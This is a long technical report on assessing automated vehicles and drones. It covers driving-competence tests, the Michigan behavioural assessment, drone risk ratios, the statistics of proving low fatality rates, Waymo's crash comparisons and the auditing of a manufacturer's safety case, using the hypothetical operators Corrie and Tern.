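The limits apply in all environmental conditions, including rain. On a road slippery enough to halve its braking, the car would need about three seconds to avoid a crash at a closing speed of 60 km/h, but it must still avoid the crash when it has only 1.64 seconds. Corrie has to make the car anticipate the cut-in and react earlier, or exclude such conditions from the ODD. Corrie may use different parameters, but it must document its assumptions and support them with data from cars in service.

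The rules for pedestrians are directly relevant to Tern's buses. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid anyone in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the person, the car only has to reduce its speed at impact by 20 km/h (European Commission). A Tern car passing a bus at 50 km/h could therefore hit someone at 30 km/h and still meet that requirement, whereas a careful driver would slow down before reaching the bus. The general duty to be free of unreasonable risk still applies, but it has no numerical threshold.

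### Driving tests for machines

Reddy and colleagues argue that collision measures miss much of what makes a driver competent. Their example is a car that parks across two bays, which may never come close to a collision. They propose a grid with driving tasks in the rows, ten qualities such as anticipation and patience in the columns, and measurable criteria in each cell. If a passer-by is directing traffic after a crash, for instance, the criteria would include how quickly the car notices and responds. Most of the work remains, because they leave the thresholds to be derived from data on good driving.

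#### The Michigan assessment

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-part test that University of Michigan researchers have run. The tester needs no access to the car's software, so an outside body could run the test.

The first part, the Behavioral Competency Test, resembles a driving test. For each task, the researchers use records of human driving to find the range of situations that occur on real roads, then grade them by difficulty. A cut-in counts as medium risk if it requires braking that only 1% to 10% of human drivers reached in such events. The researchers leave out trivial and impossible cases and sample the hardest remaining ones most densely. The car attempts each case three times and fails the whole task if it collides even once.

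The second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, estimates the car's crash rate by driving it in continuous simulated traffic. Crashes are so rare in normal traffic that nearly all the computing time would be spent simulating uneventful miles. The simulator therefore makes one nearby vehicle at a time behave dangerously far more often than real drivers do, then gives each resulting crash less weight to compensate. If simulated drivers run red lights 1,000 times as often as real ones, a crash that results counts as a thousandth of a crash.

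The results appear in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The main subject was Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system popular with researchers. It passed six of 14 tasks. These are some of them:

| Task | Cases | Cases ending in a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to a vehicle cutting in | 36 | 0% | Pass |
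| Respond to a pedestrian on a crossing | 50 | 0% | Pass |
| Turn left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 3% | Fail |
| Respond to an oncoming vehicle turning left | 99 | 56% | Fail |
| Respond to a pedestrian away from a crossing | 33 | 79% | Fail |

In the traffic simulation, Autoware crashed about once every 332 miles. That is about 1,000 times the researchers' rate for human drivers in Michigan, which is one crash every 333,000 miles. Autoware often crashed in roundabouts because, when it had the right of way, it did not slow for drivers who were plainly not going to yield.

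A simple pass mark would also hide two problems in the tasks Autoware passed. In 81% of cases, it overreacted to the vehicle cutting in. In another task, a vehicle in the next lane drifts into Autoware's lane, and Liu and colleagues classed Autoware's approach as aggressive in about half the cases.

On a test track, a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5, which needs a supervising driver, passed all ten cases. Five involved a dummy car turning across its path and five a dummy child stepping into the road. These passes are little evidence of the Tesla's safety, because a car that failed one such case in ten would still pass all ten about a third of the time. The researchers meant only to show that the method works with real cars.

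The Autoware figures have limits too. The researchers bypassed its perception software and supplied the exact position of everything around it, so the test excluded perception errors. Even so, it hit the pedestrian in 79% of cases away from a crossing. The results come from one simulated site in good weather and do not apply to commercial robotaxis. The 14 tasks represent crash types that make up 63% of reported crashes in the surrounding county, and only the traffic-light task checked compliance with traffic law.

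The most doubtful part of the method is its 95% confidence level for each task. Liu and colleagues assume that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, and in their cut-in example they set the chance of a hidden failure close to a passed case at zero. But in their own simulation, Autoware got stuck in a roundabout when another car was in one particular position relative to it, and not when that position was slightly different. Testing in continuous traffic found this fault, which Autoware's developers have since fixed, but a grid of separate cases could easily have missed it.

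#### The British and Dutch frameworks

Britain's adapted driving-test method is part of a wider assessment. *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), the government's guidance for companies seeking to run driverless pilots, pairs each requirement with a way to check it. For example, remote staff may only advise the car, and officials check this through documents and a practical assessment, which cover slow or lost connections. For the competent and careful standard, officials review the safety case and may ask for a demonstration of the car's driving before they accept the application. A company may propose another method if it explains why the result would be equivalent.

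Any pass mark based on human driving also depends on which drivers the company compares its car with. Under the draft British principles, data on human driving should come from comparable places and from British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding (*Automated vehicles*). Corrie could not use American crash data, or a sample full of speeding drivers, to make its car look safer.

Techzine's *Self-propelled cars will also have to take a driving test later on* described an early Dutch plan by RDW and the driving-test body CBR for a "driving licence S", for software, with a practical test. More recently, TNO's *Scenario-based validation of ALKS key step towards automated driving* (2024) described how RDW and the research institute TNO worked to define careful and competent lane keeping in practice. They used TNO's method of extracting scenarios from driving data and checking how well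 a set of tests represents real traffic.

Turning an examiner's judgement into numbers is slow. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe a Dutch method in which expert assessors ride with human drivers and record their opinions of the driving. Researchers then look for mathematical relationships, such as the distance to the car ahead at a given speed, that stay within a range when the assessors approve. So far they have demonstrated this for following distance on motorways, and they would have to repeat the work for many other situations and for countries with different driving habits.

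### Risk ratios for drones

Drone rules often state the requirement for avoiding other aircraft as a risk ratio, which is the number of near mid-air collisions with a detect-and-avoid system divided by the number in the same encounters without it. A near mid-air collision usually means passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A ratio of 1 means the system makes no overall difference, and a ratio above 1 means it causes more near mid-air collisions than it prevents.

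Say Tern simulates encounters that produce 1,000 near collisions when its parcel drone takes no avoiding action. With the system on, 250 of those still happen. The system also causes 50 new ones by turning the drone towards aircraft that would have missed it. The ratio is (250 + 50)/1,000 = 0.30. SORA limits this ratio to 0.66 in air-risk class "b", 0.33 in "c" and 0.1 in "d". The suburb Tern serves is class "c", so its drone just passes.

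This requirement is convenient because Tern can measure the ratio in simulation without knowing how many aircraft fly over the suburb. But the risk also depends on how often encounters occur. If a flying club opens nearby and encounters become ten times as frequent, near collisions rise tenfold while the ratio stays at 0.30.

The overall ratio also depends on the mix of aircraft. For example, a system might score 0.1 against aircraft that broadcast their position and 0.7 against those that do not. If 80% of the traffic broadcasts, the overall ratio is 0.22 and the system passes in class "c". If only half does, the ratio is 0.40 and the system fails. An authority should therefore ask for a separate ratio for each type of aircraft.

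### When every test passes

Suppose Corrie meets every limit in its hazard table, but Tern's passengers then start opening their doors into the path of cyclists. Neither the fault tree nor the driving tests cover this, because no component has failed and the car is standing still. If it kills one cyclist in five million hours, that rate alone is twice the limit for the whole car. At Tern's mileage, that is one death in seven or eight years, and the only warning before then would be bruises to cyclists and damage to doors.

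Wrong assumptions about people are harder to spot because the requirements containing them look complete. The EU's rule for turning across traffic assumes that an approaching driver reacts within 1.5 seconds and then brakes at no more than 3 m/s² (European Commission). From 50 km/h, that driver stops in 53 metres. A driver who looks up from a phone and starts braking after three seconds has only 11 of those metres left and would have to brake at 8.5 m/s², close to the limit of tyres on a dry road. Autoware's crashes in roundabouts came from a similar assumption about other drivers, and in its analysis of the 737 MAX, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a fault faster than some of them did.

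A simulation usually has assumptions about human responses built into it, so it can't test them. If Tern's simulated remote pilots always respond to an alert within five seconds, more simulated flights will not reveal that real pilots sometimes take fifteen. Corrie and Tern should list every human response on which a requirement depends, with the time allowed for it, and measure how long real people take to respond before either system launches.

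## How much evidence shows that the threshold is met

Corrie's tests show that its car meets the requirements its engineers wrote, but not that the car will cause less than one death in ten million hours. Driving the car and counting deaths would test this directly, but it would take more miles than a company can realistically drive before launch.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car causes deaths at a constant rate of r per mile, and each death is independent of the others. The chance of no deaths in n miles is then e^(−rn). A dangerous car can have a clean record by luck, so analysts find the rate at which the chance of a clean record falls to 5%, the conventional cutoff. Solving e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = 2.996, or r ≈ 3/n. After n miles without a death, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n.

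Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied this rule to automated cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that it matched this rate, an automated car would have to drive 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that a car was 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the same fleet.

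The higher the fatality rate of human drivers, the fewer miles an automated car must drive to show that it meets the threshold. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles in 2022, which reduces the required distance to 224 million miles.

Showing that a vehicle meets the EU's indicative limit of one death per ten million hours requires 30 million hours without a death. At 50 km/h, that is 1.5 billion kilometres, or about 930 million miles. Tern's 200 cars would need about 45 years to drive that far.

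One death along the way doesn't settle the matter, but it lengthens the test:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to match the US rate of 1.09 | Miles needed to meet the EU limit at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 930 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 1.5 billion |
| 2 | 580 million | 2 billion |

Cars that are safer than American drivers often fail a test that requires 275 million miles without a death. A car twice as safe has only a 22% chance of passing, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance.

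### One failure in a billion hours

Showing that a catastrophic failure condition meets aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour takes three billion hours without a failure. If Skua flew each of its twelve aircraft for 3,000 hours a year, that would take about 83,000 years.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA set out the problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also ruled out the solution of having separate teams write several versions of a program and multiplying the versions' failure rates. Multiplying is valid only if the versions fail independently, and measuring how often they fail together would take about as much testing as the original claim required.

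*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, considers an assessor who starts with almost no opinion about a program's failure rate. After t hours without a failure, that assessor should give the program an even chance of surviving another t hours. After 10,000 hours without a failure, the chance of one in the next hour is still about one in 10,000. Anyone who claims a chance of one in a billion is relying almost entirely on beliefs held before the test, so the claim depends on how well those beliefs are justified.

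This is another reason why aviation authorities set assurance levels for software instead of failure rates. Testing can provide enough evidence for looser targets. At SORA assurance level IV, Tern's parcel drone is allowed to lose control about once in 10,000 flight hours. Flying 30,000 hours without a loss of control would support that rate, and Tern's drones would do so in under four months.

### Getting by with fewer miles

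Analysts have several ways to shorten the test. Each puts an assumption in place of the missing miles.

#### Counting injuries

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains the simplest method, which is to count less severe events because they happen more often. By then, Waymo had driven 6.1 million miles with trained operators aboard, enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rate of minor collisions. All but the last of the human rates below are the ones Waymo now uses for the city streets where it operates.

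| Outcome | Human crashes per million miles | Clean miles needed to match |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death (US, all roads, counting deaths) | 0.0109 | 275 million |

Using injuries to estimate deaths assumes that deaths fall in proportion to injuries. Kalra and Paddock's figures were 77 injuries per 100 million miles, or about 71 for every death. If Corrie's car caused 80% fewer injuries but killed one person for every ten it injured, because its rare failures happened at high speed, it would cause about 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, more than human drivers do. Serious injuries are a better substitute than minor ones because they are more like deaths, though it takes longer to record enough of them.

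#### Extrapolating from near misses

Hydrologists use extreme value theory to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Praprut Songchitruksa and Andrew Tarko used the same theory in 2006 to estimate right-angle crashes at signalled junctions from how narrowly vehicles missed each other.

For each encounter, the analyst records the shortest time to collision and keeps the values below a cut-off. A curve fitted to those values shows how quickly they thin out towards zero, which is a crash. With the usual curve, the share of near misses that end in a crash is:

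(1 + ξd/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here d is the gap between the cut-off and zero, σ measures the spread of the values, and ξ describes how fast the tail dies away. Suppose Tern records 1,000 encounters a year below a cut-off of 1.5 seconds, and σ is 0.3 seconds:

| ξ | Estimated crashes a year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 |
| −0.1 | 1.0 |
| −0.2 | None, ever |

The estimate depends heavily on a number that is hard to determine precisely from near misses. Even with 1,000 near misses, the 95% interval around the estimate in the middle row runs from about 0.3 to 3.3 crashes a year.

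The method also assumes that a crash is a slightly worse near miss. That is reasonable when a car brakes a little late, but not when it never detects a pedestrian, because such crashes don't follow a series of closer and closer near misses.

#### Making danger common in simulation

Liu and colleagues use importance sampling, the weighting method behind their Michigan traffic test, to get round what they call the "curse of rarity". Suppose simulated drivers run a red light at one junction in 10,000 and hit Corrie's car in one of every 100 such cases. Corrie would have to simulate 100 million junctions to see 100 crashes. If the simulator makes red-light running 1,000 times as common, Corrie needs only 100,000 junctions to see as many.

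The estimate assumes that drivers really run red lights one time in 10,000. If they do so five times as often, the estimate for those crashes is a fifth of what it should be, and running more simulations will make it more precise without correcting the error. The simulation will also omit any behaviour that nobody put in the simulator, however the results are weighted. An auditor therefore has to check the simulator before relying on its crash rate.

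#### Starting from what is already known

Design analysis and track tests provide evidence about Corrie's safety before it drives its first mile on public roads. The rule of three doesn't include this evidence, but conservative Bayesian inference can include it with limited weight. Xingyu Zhao and colleagues applied this method to automated cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019).

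In a simple version, the assessor commits to one statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the death rate is no more than a tenth of the limit". The method then takes the least favourable set of beliefs that fits the statement. It puts the whole 90% at exactly a tenth of the limit, and the other 10% just above the limit, where an unacceptable car is most likely to get through the test by luck. After n clean miles, the confidence that the car meets the limit is:

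θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Here θ is the starting confidence, p is the limit and ε is a tenth of p. With θ at 90% and the limit at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the assessor reaches 95% confidence after 76 million miles instead of 275 million. With θ at 50%, it takes 300 million miles, so a weak starting belief does not reduce the mileage needed.

The result is therefore only as reliable as the evidence behind the 90%. If that evidence came from simulations in which pedestrians never turn back, the result will contain the same error. This version of the method also fails if a death occurs. The least favourable belief then assigns the 90% probability to a death rate of zero, which the death has disproved, so confidence drops sharply. To avoid this, the assessor must also state a lower limit for the death rate of any real car.

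### Waymo's record against human drivers

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the largest real-world comparison. It covers crashes and injuries over 56.7 million driverless miles to the end of January 2025. Waymo's crash data came from the reports that NHTSA requires, and its mileage came from Waymo's website. The human benchmark used police-reported crashes and state mileage data, matched to the same places and types of road and vehicle. The study included crashes regardless of fault and sorted them into eleven types.

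The biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer of these collisions that caused an injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer in which an airbag deployed (76% to 98%). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists also fell by statistically significant amounts, as did single-vehicle crashes and crashes that followed an earlier collision. No crash type increased significantly.

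The newest results on Waymo's data page cover 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The intervals in this table treat the human benchmark as exact, so they reflect only random variation in Waymo's counts.

| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
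| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Any injury, vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Any injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Any injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Any injury, motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Any injury, rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, mostly because other types have fallen further. Other drivers cause most of these rear-end crashes by hitting the Waymo from behind. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40% less often.

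#### Deaths

Waymo publishes no separate result for deaths because it has too few miles for a statistically significant one. Its 271.3 million miles are close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but that distance would be enough to show a death rate as low as the 2013 American rate they used only if no deaths occurred.

The figures for human drivers count deaths regardless of fault, and on that basis Waymo's record includes two. In January 2025, a speeding car ran into stopped traffic in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then struck and killed the rider. With two deaths, the upper bound on Waymo's death rate is about 2.3 per 100 million miles, roughly twice the national rate. At the national rate, about three deaths would be expected over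 the same distance, so these figures can't show whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths than human-driven cars or more.

Other evidence suggests fewer deaths. Serious injuries have fallen steeply, and Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. When its software replaced the driver who started the crash, it avoided all of them. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82%. These results depend on the simulator being accurate and on simulated road users behaving as real ones would.

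#### Insurance claims

The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared claims in which someone sought money from the party they blamed for a crash. These claims leave out most cases where a Waymo was simply struck. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results over 25.3 million miles in four cities. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with recent vehicles with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

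Insurance claims are useful because insurers record them separately from police reports, so the two comparisons are unlikely to share all the same errors. The injury result is less precise than it looks, because it rests on two claims where about 26 were expected. Allowing only for chance, the interval for the reduction is roughly 72% to 99%. *Automated vehicles* also points out that Waymo supplied the data for its side of the comparison.

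### Objections to the comparison

Some objections concern the human benchmark, but Waymo would have to be overestimating the human injury crash rate by a factor of 5.6 for the difference between its vehicles and human drivers to disappear.

NHTSA estimates that people do not report 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes to police, while automated-vehicle companies must report even minor crashes. Waymo therefore adjusts the human injury-crash rate upward in its comparisons, and acknowledges that a national correction may not suit every city. Without the correction, its cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo applies no correction in its airbag and serious-injury comparisons.

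Roads and times of day are harder to match. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' complaint that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo replies that its benchmark excludes freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The benchmark can't adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the comparison favors human drivers if Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving at night than other traffic does, and favors Waymo if they do a smaller share.

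Empty cars also complicate the injury figures, since nobody aboard can be hurt. Jang (2026) found in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that 28% of sampled driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human crashes. When Jang counted only automated cars with someone aboard, the figure rose to 44%, narrowing the gap by about 42%. Waymo's best reply is that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by the same 82% as injury crashes.

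#### Who did the research

Waymo employees wrote the main studies. The company says that journals reviewed them and that anyone can download the crash identifiers, mileage and benchmark data to repeat the calculations. Access to these data makes arithmetic errors easy to catch, but outsiders still rely on Waymo for the mileage and the original crash reports.

The IIHS study is the best independent check so far. Teoh and his two co-authors reduced 1,692 federal crash records to 977 separate incidents, then excluded those that happened on private land or under manual driving, or were not really crashes. This left 736. They read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. At least two of the three had to agree. They found that only 22% of the 736 incidents were possibly reportable.

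Of these crashes, 64 involved a driverless Waymo, over about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is 68% lower, with an interval of roughly 60% to 76% that reflects chance variation in Waymo's crash count. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, which is close to Waymo's own result.

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports results that vary by city, with crash reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but a 4% increase in Austin. The Austin figure means little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the overall human rate, drivers would have about two crashes over that distance.

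San Francisco deserves more attention because Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. Waymo's study and the one by Teoh and colleagues count different outcomes and cover different periods. Teoh and colleagues also used an average for the whole urban area, while Waymo adjusts for operating more in the denser districts, where people crash more often. That adjustment is sensible but has a large effect, so outsiders should check it first.

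Reading crash accounts also has a weakness, because the operators write them. Jang used a language model to read the accounts and compared the results with the coded fields in the same reports. In 46% of the crashes where a field listed a police agency, the account didn't mention police and the model classified the crash as not reportable. A study that relied on the text alone could easily miss crashes that should be counted.

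#### The average driver as the comparator

The comparison is with the average driver, whereas the standard in British and UN rules is a competent and careful one. Waymo agrees that a comparison with that kind of driver is worthwhile but points out that nobody knows how many miles attentive, sober people drive. It instead uses a model of such a driver in simulation.

The gap between careful and average drivers probably matters less than the critics suggest. In the earlier example, careful drivers crashed 29% less often than average. If Waymo were compared with those drivers, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to about 75%. To eliminate the reduction entirely, careful drivers would have to crash less than a fifth as often as average.

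### What a software update does to old miles

The rule of three assumes a constant rate. If Corrie changes its software halfway through the test, the n miles with no deaths are two shorter tests of different systems. The first test is evidence about the new version only if that version is at least as safe as the old one, which is usually what the company is trying to prove.

Waymo pools nearly all its driverless miles, regardless of which software or hardware the vehicles used. It argues that splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part, that researchers also pooled data for automatic emergency braking, and that recent miles dominate the total because the service has grown so fast. It relies on its safety case, not its crash statistics, to approve each release.

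The pooled crash rate is a reasonable measure of the service's record so far, but it is weak evidence about the version on the road today. Suppose Waymo's cars had 0.5 injury crashes per million miles for the first 256 million miles, and then an update made them as dangerous as human drivers for the last 15 million. The pooled rate would be 0.68, still 82% below the human rate.

Waymo drove roughly 15 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. If it released a new version every month, each could drive enough miles to compare its injury crash rate with the human rate. For serious injuries, only a version with none could be shown just to match the human rate, and there would be too few miles to compare deaths. Tern drives 10 million miles a year, so if it released a new version every two months, each would drive about 1.7 million. A version with no injury crashes would have an upper bound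 of 1.8 injury crashes per million miles, about half the human rate in Waymo's cities. One injury crash would raise the bound to 2.8, and a second would raise it to 3.8, which is no longer below the human rate.

Miles driven before a change still provide some evidence of safety if the change is small and the company can show what it affects. New map labels probably leave most of the evidence valid, while a new system for predicting what pedestrians will do leaves very little valid evidence about pedestrians. There is no agreed formula for the cases in between. The large AI models that now handle the whole driving task make these cases harder to judge, because retraining can change behaviour in situations the engineers did not intend to affect.

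### What other operators have published

NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven. IIHS counted the crashes that people would probably have reported to police and found 50 involving Cruise, 10 involving Zoox and 10 involving other companies, but it could not calculate crash rates without mileage. Others can calculate Waymo's crash rate because it publishes its mileage voluntarily, which its competitors have mostly not done.

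Waymo's results can't be generalized to the whole industry, as Cruise's record shows. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared the two companies in San Francisco, using mileage the companies had reported to a California regulator. Waymo's crash rate was below the human benchmark over about a million driverless miles, while Cruise's was well above it over about three-quarters of a million.

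Because mileage data are missing, Jang's study compares the mix of crashes instead of their rate. Across all operators, crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of automated cars' crashes as of human drivers' crashes, and single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share. In the more severe rear-end crashes, automated cars struck another vehicle about an eighth as often as they were struck. With Waymo removed, the ratio was similar, but its interval ran from zero to nearly a half. These results show that automated cars have a different mix of crashes from human drivers, but they do not show that automated cars crash less often.

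Even that comparison is easy to get wrong, because Waymo records a driverless car as having no operator, while Cruise recorded a remote operator. Jang found that a search for crashes from 2021 to 2024 with no operator returned 455 Waymo incidents and one from another company.

Tesla has driven too few driverless miles for its crash rate to be very informative. ifeng Technology (2026), a Chinese news site relaying a report by the American outlet Electrek, put the total at about 380,000 in July. Even with no injury crashes over that distance, the upper bound on Tesla's injury crash rate would be about 7.9 per million miles, twice the human rate in Waymo's cities.

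## Auditing the safety case and the organisation behind it

Corrie wrote its own safety case, chose most of the evidence in it and wants to launch. An auditor has to judge whether the case would persuade someone with no stake in the launch, and whether Corrie would notice if the case stopped being true. The EU's 2022 rules split this work into an assessment of the vehicle's "safety concept", meaning the measures that keep it free of unreasonable risk, and an audit of the safety management system (SMS).

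### The audit in order

The auditor first fixes the scope, which consists of the vehicle, the ODD and the software version. Corrie has to show the version number on an actual car, and the auditor compares it with the number on the test records. Corrie must also declare any automated functions that are installed but switched off (European Commission). It is not enough for Corrie to say that the tests used "essentially the same" software. If a third of the results predate the rewrite of the pedestrian software, Corrie must explain why each one still applies or repeat the test.

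The auditor next checks the hazard list. The EU text names subjects that the manufacturer's analysis must cover, including component failures and some that are easier to forget, such as misuse by passengers, mistakes by remote staff, tampering and poor maintenance. The auditor compares Corrie's list with these subjects, then asks when and why Corrie added its ten newest entries, because a list that has not changed since the design review is a bad sign. Good entries come from crash reports, complaints and Tern's staff.

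The auditor then traces claims to evidence. EU rules call for spot checks that the argument is understandable and logical, and that Corrie has implemented it in the car. The auditor follows some claims down to the raw results, and some results back up to the claims they support. Problems include a test plan with no results, a summary whose data nobody can find, and one file used to support two claims when it might not cover both. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) tested language models as reviewers of safety cases. One model raised the last of these objections to a case for Baidu's Apollo driving software, which used the same test logs to support a claim about design and another about operation.

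#### Repeating the evidence

The auditor can't recheck every record, so they take a sample. If 60 test records drawn at random from several thousand all match the raw data, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the records are wrong. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 records, all of which must match. Neither sample would reliably include a single doctored file, so the auditor also picks some records deliberately, especially narrow passes and tests of the worst hazards.

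Corrie should then rerun some of the tests while the auditor watches. The auditor also asks how many attempts each pass took. A car that fails a test 30% of the time has a 97% chance of passing at least once in three tries, so a pass is weak evidence if Corrie kept only the last run.

#### Examining the SMS

Manuals can show that a process exists, but the EU rules also require people to follow it. The auditor therefore picks a report from Corrie's confidential channel and finds out who read it, what they decided and whether any change reached the cars. If several hundred engineers have reported nothing in a year, they probably don't trust the channel.

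Interviews work best one at a time and without managers present. At Tern, the auditor could have asked remote workers whom to tell if cars kept stopping late beside buses, and would have learned within ten minutes that nobody there knew. The auditor also reads Corrie's internal audits, which the EU text suggests holding every two years, and checks whether anyone fixed the problems recorded in them.

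#### Confirmatory tests

By now the auditor knows which parts of the case look weak, and the authority can order tests of them, choosing the speeds, angles and targets. The EU's minimum set includes a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h, a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h and cut-ins so late that no car could avoid a crash. The car must also not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something harmless, such as a manhole cover. Testers also simulate faults by feeding false signals into the system.

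It is a bad sign if Corrie asks for the exact test settings in advance. Corrie may modify the car for the track, for example by loading a special map, but must document the change and show that it does not affect the results. The car's behaviour must also match Corrie's description of it. If the file says the car will brake for the dummy and it swerves instead, that casts doubt on the file even though the car passed the test.

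#### Findings and conditions

A useful finding identifies the evidence and sets a condition that someone can check:

| Finding | Grade | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated pedestrians never turn back | Major | No service on streets with bus stops until Corrie adds this behaviour and repeats the runs |
| Remote staff do not know where to report hazards | Major | Corrie and Tern agree a procedure and rehearse it before launch |
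| Four of 60 test records lack a software version | Minor | Corrie corrects its records within 60 days, and the auditor samples 60 more |

The technical service must record which version of each document it inspected, so that another auditor can retrace its work. The EU's template for the results attached to the certificate includes the chosen test scenarios but not the individual test reports.

Corrie's SMS certificate lasts up to three years, but the next audit should come sooner if Corrie makes a major software change, Tern enters a new city or an SPI crosses its limit. The auditor can avoid arguments about these triggers by setting them in advance.

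### One claim, traced to the end

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is showing flashing red lights, and real robotaxis have sometimes failed to do so. Suppose Corrie claims that its car illegally passes such a bus no more than once in 10,000 encounters. The claim rests on four sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Corrie's evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
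| The car recognises the bus and its lights | 600 track runs without a failure | The lights were already flashing at the start of every run |
| It knows when the law requires a stop | Traffic rules stored for each area | States have different rules for oncoming traffic on divided roads |
| It stops before reaching the bus | The same 600 runs | The track was always dry |
| It waits until the lights go off | Simulations and instructions for remote staff | A remote worker might wrongly tell the car that it can go |

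By the rule of three, 600 clean runs show only that the car fails less than about once in 200 encounters. If Tern's cars meet 5,000 of these buses a year, that would allow 25 illegal passes a year. Corrie's claim allows one every two years, a rate 50 times lower, and simulation has to provide the evidence for that difference.

The first doubt is the most serious. Real buses often switch on their red lights as a car approaches, when the car may already have decided to pass. The auditor could discover that the tests omit this case by watching the test videos. Running 100 tests with the lights coming on at different distances would start to fill the gap, whereas another 10,000 with the lights already on would not.

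The SPI for this claim is the number of illegal passes, and Corrie sets the limit at two in a school year. If the claim is true, Tern would reach that limit by chance about one year in eleven. If the true rate is one in 200, Tern would reach it after about three school weeks.

That works only if Tern can count the passes. A car that does not recognise a school bus will not log an encounter with one, so its own records could look perfect. Tern needs another source, such as people who review a sample of recordings or the cameras that many school districts fit to their buses. If the count comes only from the car's logs, the auditor should reject the SPI.

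### Checking the simulator

Much of Corrie's case depends on simulation, so the simulator needs its own assessment. The European Commission sets out five properties to examine, which the auditor can apply to Corrie's simulation of people stepping out from behind buses:

| Property | What the auditor asks | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the simulator represent, and what are the risks of using it? | It cannot make a pedestrian turn back |
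| Accuracy | How closely does it reproduce real measurements? | Corrie compared only the averages |
| Correctness | Are its data and algorithms sound and robust? | Smaller time steps give a different crash rate |
| Usability | What training and experience do its users need? | The only engineer who understood the settings has left |
| Fitness for purpose | Does it suit this ODD and this assessment? | Corrie checked it against data from dry motorways |

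A small error in the simulator can greatly change the estimated risk. Corrie's 50,000 simulated encounters included ten crashes, which gave its figure of one in 5,000. Suppose the auditor compares the simulator with the track tests and finds that the real car needs 0.4 metres more to stop. In another 90 simulated encounters, the car stopped with less than 0.4 metres to spare. If those count as crashes, the rate is one in 500, and the estimate of serious injuries from these encounters rises from one every fifty years to one every five years.

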